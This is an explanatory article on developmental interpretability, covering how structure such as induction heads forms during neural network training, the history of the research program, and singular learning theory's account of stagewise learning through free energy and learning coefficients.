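# Developmental Interpretability: Its Origins and Research Agenda

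## What is developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how internal structure forms in a neural network during training, whereas most research on the inner workings of neural networks examines a network after training has finished. It is somewhat like embryology, which explains an animal's body by following its growth from a fertilized egg. The term also refers more narrowly to a research program that four researchers announced in July 2023, which pursues this study using singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics.

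The nonprofit Timaeus, which started in October 2023, did most of the program's work. Its founders helped start a larger organization, Resolution, in June 2026. People concerned with AI safety took up the program because they hoped, as *Announcing Timaeus* explained, that detecting and understanding changes during training would make it possible to prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviors from developing.

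### Parameters, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Together with the network's fixed architecture, the parameters determine its output for any input. The small language models common in this research have a few million parameters, while large commercial ones have billions or trillions. Before training, the parameters are random, so the network's output is meaningless.

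The loss measures error. A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a large body of text. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting.

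Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way of moving downhill. At each step the training program takes a small random batch of text, works out which change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and makes a small change of that kind:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w is the list of parameters, L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Engineers use refinements of this rule, but none of them specifies which internal structures the network should have. The structures in a trained network form through many thousands of these small corrections.

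A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters at one moment of training. It is a working network, so researchers can run and analyze it as they would the final one. Some public collections of models include checkpoints from throughout training, but companies seldom release them for their own models. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, described this shortage as one of the main obstacles to this work in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

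### Features, circuits and the induction head

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, usually after training. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Millions of unlabeled numbers don't explain the computation, so researchers look for larger units, called features and circuits.

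A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a geometric structure in the space of the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The structure's activity must predict the presence of the concept, and strengthening or suppressing it must change the network's behavior accordingly. The structure is often a direction in that space. It is usually not a single neuron, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together perform part of the network's computation.

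The induction head is the most common example in this literature. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in successive layers, each containing several attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, weighting some earlier tokens more than others. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. On text of the form "A B ... A", an induction head raises the probability that the next token is B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

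The computation takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" now contains information about "cat". In the later layer, the induction head operates at the second "cat" and gives high weight to positions that contain information about a preceding "cat". It therefore attends to "sat" and copies it forward as its prediction. A single ordinary layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common until the previous-token head supplies it.

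Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads with a behavioral test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, phrases memorized from the training text can't help. The same rule works for any tokens, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of common phrases.

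Induction heads are a cleaner example than most. According to Barez and colleagues, later analyses treat them more as parts of circuits that span many features and layers than as self-contained devices. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier tokens to better predict later ones. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large models.

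### Reading a network through its history

A finished network contains everything it has learned at once, and working out even one circuit can take a great deal of labor. Developmental interpretability is based on the idea that the order in which structure forms may be easier to understand than the finished network. Training starts from random parameters, which contain no learned structure, and each checkpoint differs from the previous one only by what training changed in between. If those changes arrive in reasonably distinct pieces, a researcher can study each piece as it appears and build up an account of the whole network.

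*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) follows a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters through training. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common phrases of several tokens. Previous-token heads formed next, and induction heads last. One would expect this order from the circuit, since an induction head has nothing to match against until a previous-token head is in place. Someone who did not know the circuit could have taken the order as a clue to how its parts depend on each other, though not as proof.

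Looking only at the final checkpoint can also mislead researchers. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, which often develop neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers kept such neurons from developing during training, performance improved, even though the neurons look essential. A structure may be left over from an early phase of training, as the human tailbone is left over from an ancestor, and researchers can't tell this from the finished network alone.

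Training also allows experiments that a finished network does not. Deleting an induction head from a trained model shows that the model now depends on it, but not whether the formation of induction heads gave the model its in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that a single layer had access to the information a previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier. Changing when induction heads could form also changed when the ability appeared, which is better evidence that they cause it than finding both in a trained model.

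Studying the history of training does not replace analyzing the network itself. Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), published in The Gradient, argues for studying training but concedes that many simple claims don't require it, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates in the presence of a certain property. Causal claims still require interventions, whichever checkpoints one examines. Structures can also change roles after they form. Barez and colleagues cite work in which induction heads later turn into heads of a different type, which are then mainly responsible for the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. A record of what formed and when must therefore include what later training reused or discarded.

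### The embryology analogy

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023), the post that announced the program, took the name from developmental biology, which tries to understand an organism through the key steps of its development from an embryo. The post added that although every mouse is different, the organs of all mice fit together in the same way, and biology depends on this regularity. Interpretability would likewise need networks that start from different random parameters to develop similar structures. Otherwise, researchers would have to study each network from scratch.

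Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took the comparison furthest. They used the same kind of 3-million-parameter model, which has 16 attention heads. For a large sample of tokens in context, they estimated each head's susceptibility, which measures how the head responds to a small change in the data. Here the change was a slight increase in the frequency of that token in that context. This gave each token a profile of 16 numbers. They treated tokens as cells and the profiles as the counterpart of gene expression, then plotted the result with UMAP, a technique for flattening many-dimensional data, which biologists also use on real embryos.

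Early in training, the plot is a thin, snakelike shape with different kinds of token mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit forms, it thickens and tokens that complete a repeated pattern separate from the rest. The plot also shows a "spacing fin", a group of spaces and line breaks arranged by how many others came before them. This suggests that the model has a structure for counting spaces that nobody had noticed, though Wang and colleagues could not yet explain how it works. Four training runs from different random starts produced much the same overall shape, even though different heads performed the computations in each. This gives some support to the mouse argument, though the evidence comes from only one very small architecture.

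The analogy's limits are easy to forget when looking at the pictures. An animal's body consists of its cells, but the "cells" here are pieces of text, so the snake shows how the model treats the data, not how the model's parts are arranged. "Back" and "belly" are names for statistical axes. Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP distorts distances and that the fin is probably due in part to how their software splits text into tokens.

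A more basic difference is that an embryo inherits a genome shaped by natural selection over many generations, whereas a network starts from random numbers and gets its structure from the data, the architecture and the training rule. The regularity of animal development is therefore no reason in itself to expect regularity in networks, and evidence for it has to come from experiments on networks. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can reload an old checkpoint, change one condition and train again from there, which no embryologist can do with an embryo.

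Saphra prefers a comparison with evolution, which draws attention to leftovers and accidents of history, but also says that SGD is not literally biological evolution. Some of the program's researchers hope that the comparison with embryology is more than an analogy. The mathematician René Thom proposed in 1972 that the stages of embryonic development correspond to singularities, points where the geometry of a surface changes character. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the changes in their plots likewise reflect changes in the geometry of the loss landscape.

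### Two senses of the name

In the broad sense, developmental interpretability is the study, by any method, of how a network's structure changes during training. Saphra, for example, proposed taking whatever analysis one plans to run on the final checkpoint and running it on several earlier ones as well. More recently, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders, auxiliary networks that learn a shared set of features for several checkpoints, to observe when features emerge, rotate and degenerate. This method does not rely on SLT. Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for this whole area.

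In the narrow sense, developmental interpretability is the research program founded in 2023. The founding post says that it "studies how structure incrementally emerges through phase transitions during training". The post takes its definition of a phase transition from SLT, where the term means roughly a sudden shift from one kind of solution to another. It credits Saphra with much the same basic idea, and Jesse Hoogland, one of the post's four authors, commented that the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. This difference matters for judging evidence. If language models reliably learn short phrases before they form induction heads, that supports the broad idea, but it could be true even if SLT were no use in explaining how networks train.

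The survey by Barez and colleagues shows how the field used the term in 2026. They list developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations and define it as research that aims to describe mathematically how a model's representations, effective complexity and capabilities emerge during training. They say its central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyze at a fixed checkpoint leave measurable signs during training. Their main example of such a sign is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity from SLT. But they also count ordinary feature and circuit analysis across checkpoints among its methods, so their definition falls between the broad and narrow senses.

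Barez and colleagues distinguish developmental interpretability, which they describe as mainly seeking scientific explanation, from a related orientation called "Interpretability Across Time", which aims to forecast what a model will become and to intervene in its training. The founders of developmental interpretability did not make this distinction. In their 2023 post, they hoped that researchers could intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or stop a training run when they detected them. Under the survey's classification, that part of the original program would belong to Interpretability Across Time.

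## Where did the idea come from?

Developmental interpretability combined a theory from mathematical statistics with observations about how neural networks train. Sumio Watanabe had worked on the theory for two decades, with little attention from AI researchers. People studying language models and a chess program had reported that some structures form abruptly during training. Daniel Murfet, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and a few others brought the two together in the first half of 2023.

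### Singular learning theory reaches Melbourne

Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, studies Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and revises those probabilities as data arrives. Standard theorems about this process assume that any change to the parameters changes what the model does. Neural networks violate this assumption because many different settings produce exactly the same outputs. Watanabe proved theorems that hold without this assumption and published the first main results in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

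The book had few readers in AI. Liam Carroll, who studied the theory under Murfet, suggests two reasons in a series of posts, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*. The book relies on highly technical algebraic geometry, and it concerns Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks with SGD. When Murfet took up the subject, the people working on it were mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators in Japan.

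Murfet is an algebraic geometer who was then at the University of Melbourne. On the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), he recalled that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on scaling laws convinced him that deep learning might have real scientific content. Scaling laws describe the regular way in which networks improve as they get larger and train on more data. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought its claim that geometry is useful for statistics "can't possibly be true". He put the book away and came back to it later.

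*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) made the case for the theory to deep learning researchers. One of its arguments concerns the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing statistical models. The rule adds a penalty of (d/2) log n to a model's total error, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. With millions of parameters, the penalty is so large that the rule would almost never favor a neural network. But the derivation of the rule is valid only for models without redundant parameters. Watanabe's corrected penalty is λ log n, where λ, the learning coefficient, can be much smaller than d/2. By this measure, a very large network can still be a simple model, which would fit with how well such networks perform in practice.

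In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with three inputs and hidden layers of five units, then froze the early layers. They averaged the predictions of many plausible settings of the remaining parameters instead of using the single best one. The averaged predictions generalized better to new data, as the theory implies. When applied to the last two layers, a standard approximation that treats the loss landscape as a simple bowl had errors at least ten times larger than the other averaging methods. In another family of small networks, they also confirmed that λ is lower when the pattern to be learned is simpler. These results support the theory in networks with a few dozen parameters. Murfet and colleagues left for future work the task of connecting the theory to how people train large networks.

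Carroll's master's thesis of October 2021 applied the theory to phase transitions. Physicists distinguish first-order transitions, in which a system jumps from one state to another, as when water boils, from second-order transitions, in which the state changes continuously but its response to further change is discontinuous, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, reports finding both kinds in simple two-layer networks. He varied the true distribution, the process that generates the data, and observed how the Bayesian posterior over the network's parameters responded. The transitions the theory describes therefore do occur in real, if tiny, networks. But he observed them in an idealized Bayesian learner as its task changed, not in a single network as SGD trained it on a fixed task.

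### Sudden changes during training

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly, but some structures inside the model can form abruptly. The best-known example was induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had seen form in a short window early in training. In that window, in-context learning improved sharply and the loss curve showed a small bump.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found abrupt changes in a much simpler setting, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The networks often stored more features than they had neurons, which is called superposition (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023). A slight change in how rare or important a feature was could switch a network between ignoring the feature, giving it its own direction,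 and storing it in superposition with others. In some training runs, the loss also fell in a series of sudden drops as features jumped from one geometric arrangement to another. The networks were small enough that mathematicians could hope to analyze these jumps exactly, and the Melbourne group later chose the networks as a test case.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether it nevertheless acquires human chess concepts, and when. They took checkpoints from throughout training and fitted a linear probe for every concept at every layer. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a concept from the network's activations. The concepts ranged from the existence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn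 can stop) to an evaluation of the whole position. Plotting the probes' accuracy showed what the network had learned, when, and in which layers.

Many of the concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. Early in training, the network's evaluation of who was winning depended mainly on material, the value of the pieces on the board, but king safety and mobility became important only much later. McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe shows only a correlation. If the activations predict king safety, it doesn't follow that the network uses that concept to choose its moves.

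These findings made sudden change during training a respectable research subject, but they do not establish that most of a network's structure forms suddenly. Induction heads are one kind of circuit, and the toy models have only a few neurons. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) notes that work on precipitous changes has generally focused on specific behaviors or subnetworks. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had conjectured more broadly that "phase changes are everywhere", and Hoogland and colleagues quoted him when they announced their program. Carroll wrote in his posts that no agreed theory connected the reported transitions to one another, and he proposed SLT as the foundation for one.

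### Earlier calls to study training

The founders credited the idea of studying networks through their training to both Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* and an earlier survey, *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2022). In the survey, Teehan, Clinciu and colleagues found too little research on how functional units, parts of a network that group related functions, emerge in large language models. They urged researchers to base the study of these models on how their internal structure changes during training.

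Saphra had written her doctoral thesis on the training dynamics of language models. She uses "interpretability creationism" to mean explaining a finished model as if it had no history. Her essay in The Gradient begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries Europeans thought the host bird was honored to raise the cuckoo's chick. Only someone who considers how the cuckoo evolved can see that the host is being duped. Similarly, a researcher who finds a neat pattern in a trained network may invent a pleasing story about its purpose.

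Saphra also drew on evolution for ideas about what to look for. Some structures may depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light. Others may compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell comes to rely less on its eyes.

Saphra had nearly made the creationist's mistake herself. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that each cluster occupied its own basin in the loss landscape and that training runs became trapped there. But the runs in one cluster might have just been slower, and would eventually have joined the other. Earlier checkpoints helped settle the question by showing that models near the center of a cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of it as training continued, although some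 other models moved to the better cluster. Saphra was already using the geometry of the loss landscape to explain how models behave, without SLT.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which Saphra coauthored, appeared two months after the developmental interpretability program was announced and tested the idea of competition by experiment. It concerns masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. During training, these models abruptly develop attention heads that follow grammatical relations between words, and grammatical abilities come afterward. When the researchers suppressed this attention structure, the abilities failed to develop, so the structure was necessary for them. But suppressing it only briefly produced a better model overall, because the structure had been competing with other useful traits. The experiments provided strong evidence about cause and effect in a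 sudden change by intervening in training rather than relying on a theory of phase transitions.

Hoogland saw the emphasis on SLT's phase transitions as the new program's main departure from Saphra's proposal. But he added that the program would start by doing roughly what she had recommended, to find out whether the expected transitions existed. The difference was therefore mostly in what the founders expected to find.

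In *Embryology of AI*, a later episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hoogland explained why that expectation mattered. Studying how a network changes during training makes the network easier to understand only if there are far fewer changes to study than parameters. There are too many training steps to study individually, so researchers need a larger unit. SLT provided one, the phase transition, which Hoogland compared to a developmental stage in biology. Saphra's proposal doesn't require such a unit, so it doesn't depend on training dividing into stages.

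### How the theory reached alignment researchers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to people's preferences and ethical principles. Murfet had read about it, partly because of his student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, but did not connect it with his mathematics until Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask what SLT could contribute. Murfet overlooked the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician seemed far from statistical learning, and he saw a large gap between Watanabe's theorems and the way SGD trains networks.

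Murfet changed his mind as he read more about alignment and came to expect rapid progress in AI. He told AXRP that he had valued mathematics as a collective human effort to which he could make a small contribution. That seemed a weaker reason to spend a career on it if machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents, and understanding the machines began to seem more important. In a separate AXRP interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland credited Murfet as the person who "really put forth this agenda of applying SLT to alignment". Murfet said that Gietelink Oldenziel's questions prompted him to start on it.

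Beginning in January 2023, Hoogland introduced the theory to a wider audience through explanatory posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The first post disputed a popular explanation of why networks generalize, which is that SGD settles in broad basins of the loss landscape. Hoogland argued that these basins are actually valleys with level floors, along which the parameters can change without affecting the loss. The more freedom the parameters have to change in this way, the fewer of them are effectively in use. The points that matter most are singularities, such as places where two level paths cross.

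Hoogland's greatest doubt was whether results about Bayesian inference apply to SGD at all. A reader worried instead that such a theory would do more to make AI capable than safe. Hoogland replied that he shared this concern but thought the benefits of understanding networks currently outweighed it. He also suggested that the sudden changes alignment researchers feared might be discrete changes in the singularities near a network's parameters, and that understanding singularities could help people anticipate these sudden changes. That exchange already contained most of the reasoning behind developmental interpretability.

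Carroll's *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* followed later in 2023, with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund and with Murfet as editor. It turned his thesis into a course for readers with basic calculus and Bayesian statistics. Carroll separated the theorems, which Watanabe had proved, from their application to modern deep learning and alignment, which he called "still speculative". Some readers doubted that so much mathematics was necessary, and one argued that counting how many settings of a network's discrete parameters produce each function leads to the same conclusions. Another thought the posts were unfair to the older theory of learning, parts of which already measure a model by the range of its possible behaviors instead of its number of parameters. That reader still agreed that the older measures fail to explain why neural networks generalize. Carroll had planned to include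 a short outline of a new research agenda, but it became the separate post that founded developmental interpretability.

### The June 2023 summit

Hoogland, Murfet and their collaborators organized a two-week meeting on SLT and alignment, starting on June 19, 2023. They announced it as *Singularities against the Singularity*, a pun on the hypothetical moment when AI progress escapes human control. The first week, held online, introduced the mathematics and included lectures on thermodynamics, alignment and mechanistic interpretability. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, invited anyone to join for free, and the Topos Institute streamed the tutorials. The second week, in Berkeley, featured research talks and a closer study of the geometry behind the toy models of superposition. The program also had a hackathon to build new tools from the theory.

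Toy models gave the mathematicians and the interpretability researchers a common subject. Elhage and colleagues had seen sudden changes in these networks, and the networks were simple enough for the Melbourne group to calculate what SLT predicts about them. Carroll also presented the phase transitions from his thesis. The organizers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures, in which Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, asks what he called "kind of basic questions".

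According to Hoogland and colleagues, Watanabe explained in his keynote address that phase transitions dominate learning in modern learning machines such as neural networks. As more data comes in, the Bayesian posterior can shift suddenly between qualitatively different configurations of the network. This became the theoretical basis of the program, but it describes how an ideal learner's beliefs change with the amount of data. The founders could only conjecture that it also describes a network during training.

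Alignment soon entered the SLT literature as well. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), a review of the mathematics, mentions developmental interpretability in a section on alignment. It points out that the role of a parameter in a singular model is not uniquely determined, so inspecting the parameters alone cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

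The summit's lectures also covered catastrophe theory, which comes from the work of René Thom. The theory describes systems like a ball resting in one of two valleys while the landscape slowly changes shape. The ball hardly moves until its valley flattens out and disappears, and then it rolls into the other one. Thom classified the ways gradual changes can produce such jumps. The founders acknowledged an intellectual debt to his book *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis*, which applies the idea to embryos, and called its research program "inspiring (if controversial)".

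Murfet had sketched the comparison with developmental biology by mid-2023, and Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed it further. The founding post followed on July 12, ten days after the summit was due to end. A year later, Murfet said it had been "quite a speculative proposal" because many questions remained about whether Bayesian learning has anything to do with training by SGD.

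## Why would singular learning theory expect learning to happen in stages?

Singular learning theory describes learning as a tradeoff between fitting the data and staying simple, in which fit matters more as data accumulates. Nearly all the probability can be on a simple but inaccurate solution at first, then shift quite suddenly to a more complex and accurate one. A series of these shifts would amount to learning in stages. The argument requires a model in which some solutions are simpler than others in a particular geometric sense, which is true of neural networks.

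### Regular and singular models

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, its probabilities for the parameter settings before any data arrives. After n data points it has a posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × e^(−nL(w))

Here L(w) is the average loss of the setting w on those n points. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, e^(−nL(w)) is the probability that a network with parameters w assigns to the whole dataset. Probability shifts toward the settings that predicted the data well.

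In a regular model, different settings always make different predictions, and the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like a bowl. One example is estimating the average height of a population, which involves a single parameter. As the number of people measured, n, grows, the posterior becomes a bell curve around the true average. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so measuring four times as many people halves the uncertainty. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem establishes this behavior for regular models in general. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) contrasts this single, steady narrowing with what can happen in singular models, which lack at least one of the two properties of regular models.

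Neural networks are singular because their parameters are redundant. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) point out in *The Loss Kernel* that the size of an individual weight can therefore be arbitrary. Parameters are also redundant when a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, because its incoming weights can then take any value without changing the network's behavior.

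Ignored neurons matter more than rescaling for the theory of stages. The weights of a ReLU network can be rescaled at every setting, so rescaling doesn't make one solution simpler than another. But a solution that uses ten neurons leaves more weights free to vary than one that uses fifty, so the amount of freedom differs across the loss landscape.

### Measuring simplicity by volume

Watanabe's measure of simplicity is based on how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one. Choose a small tolerance ε and consider all the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. They fill some volume of parameter space, and this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast:

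volume ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The full formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly than ε^λ.

Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the interval for the flatter loss, w⁴, is ten times as long (0.2 compared with 0.02), and this ratio grows as ε shrinks.

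If the data fully determines d parameters, each with a bowl-shaped loss, the good settings form a small d-dimensional ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to ε^(1/2), so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, as in every regular model. In simple cases, λ is the sum of a contribution from each direction. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explain that a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, and an unused direction adds nothing. For example, the loss (u + v)² has two parameters, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the good settings form a strip and λ is 1/2.

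Counting directions fails where sets of good settings cross. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. Its loss is a²b², so any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero loss, and these settings form two lines that cross at the origin. Levine (2026) calculates in *Math for AI Safety* that λ is again 1/2, but the volume has an extra factor of log(1/ε). If a and b range from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.0001, the good settings cover an area of about 0.22, compared with about 0.0003 for the ordinary bowl a² + b².

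The learning coefficient, λ, depends on the data as well as the model. A standard example is a model that mixes two bell curves, with one parameter for the mixing proportion and two for the centers. If the data comes from a single bell curve, the model's second curve is redundant, and *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) reports that λ is 3/4. If the data comes from two distinct bell curves, it determines all three parameters, and λ is 3/2. Murfet and colleagues list this dependence on the true distribution among the main differences between singular and regular models.

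Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole parameter space. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) applied the same definition to the neighborhood of a single minimum to get that solution's local learning coefficient (LLC), λ. They describe it as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Halving the tolerance reduces the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the settings that remain. They also proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameter coordinates. Some older curvature-based measures of a minimum's flatness lack this property.

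"Simple" in this sense describes how easily a particular model can implement a solution, not how easily a person could describe it. Lau and colleagues constructed a one-parameter model to illustrate the difference:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ is a plain function, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data comes from f₁, the best setting is w = 1 and the coefficient is 1/2. If the data comes from the lookup table, the best setting is w = 0, where w⁸ is extremely flat, and the coefficient is only 1/16. For this model, the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, and suspect that in real networks the two kinds of simplicity are closer, but they have no proof of this.

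### The free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on both its lowest loss and its volume of good settings. Suppose the lowest loss in a region is L. A setting whose loss is L + ε has a weight of e^(−nL) × e^(−nε) in the posterior, apart from the prior. The second factor is close to 1 when ε is much smaller than 1/n, and negligible when ε is much larger. Only settings within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much, and they fill a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this weight:

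F ≈ nL + λ log n

All logarithms here are natural. The first term measures how badly the region's best setting fits the data, and the second is Watanabe's penalty for complexity. A region's posterior probability falls exponentially as its free energy rises, so a region whose free energy is lower than another's by 5 is about 150 times as probable.

This sketch is heuristic, but Watanabe proved that the formula holds as the number of data points goes to infinity. The next term is −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the remaining terms stay bounded. The proof assumes that the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the parameters and that its random variation is limited near the best parameter values. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable the second assumption is for networks trained on real data.

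### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. Solution A is crude and simple, with a loss of 0.30 and λ = 5. Solution B is more accurate and more complex, with a loss of 0.28 and λ = 25. Their free energies are:

F_A = 0.30n + 5 log n

F_B = 0.28n + 25 log n

B saves 0.02 in loss on every data point, but has a complexity penalty that is higher by 20 log n. The two are equal when 0.02n = 20 log n, that is, when n is 1,000 times its own logarithm. This happens near n = 9,100. (The equation also has a solution just above n = 1, but the formula is meaningless for so little data.)

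| Data points (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334.5 | 452.7 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 5,000 | 1,542.6 | 1,612.9 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 9,000 | 2,745.5 | 2,747.6 | A, by about 8 to 1 |
| 9,500 | 2,895.8 | 2,889.0 | B, by about 900 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 6,049.5 | 5,847.6 | B, overwhelmingly |

B's advantage from fitting the data better grows in proportion to n, while its extra penalty grows only with log n, so B must eventually have the lower free energy. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Between 9,000 and 9,500 data points, the dataset grows by less than 6%, yet the odds go from 8:1 in favor of A to 900:1 in favor of B. The typical loss of settings drawn from the posterior would therefore show a long plateau near 0.30, then a sharp drop to about 0.28.

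This is a Bayesian phase transition, the kind of sudden shift that Watanabe described at the 2023 summit. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines it by comparing the free energies of two regions. A transition occurs at a critical sample size if one region has the lower free energy at smaller sample sizes and the other has the lower free energy at larger ones.

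### What a switch requires

For two solutions A and B, the free energies cross when

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

If B fits better, the denominator is positive, so a crossing can occur only if B is also more complex. If B fits better and is simpler, it dominates from the beginning. So to leading order, any solution that takes over later must have both a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient.

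Regular models lack this mechanism. Even if the loss landscape had several bowls, each would have a coefficient of d/2, so the complexity penalties would cancel and the deepest bowl would be favored, apart from the effect of the smaller terms in the formula. In a singular model the coefficients can differ, so a shallower valley can be favored for a while.

With more than two solutions, the theory can predict more than two stages. Suppose the invented network also has a solution C, with a loss of 0.27 and λ = 65. C overtakes B near n = 42,600, so the learner passes through three stages, with the loss falling and the complexity rising at each switch. But not every solution produces a stage. If C instead had a loss of 0.25 and λ = 45, it would overtake A near n = 7,100, before B could, and the learner would skip B. Chen and colleagues show that, ignoring the smaller terms, each transition in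 a series must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before.

The theory therefore allows stages but doesn't guarantee them. A network learns in stages, in this Bayesian sense, only if its loss landscape contains distinct solutions with suitable losses and learning coefficients. We can't tell from the free energy formula whether a language model's landscape has such solutions.

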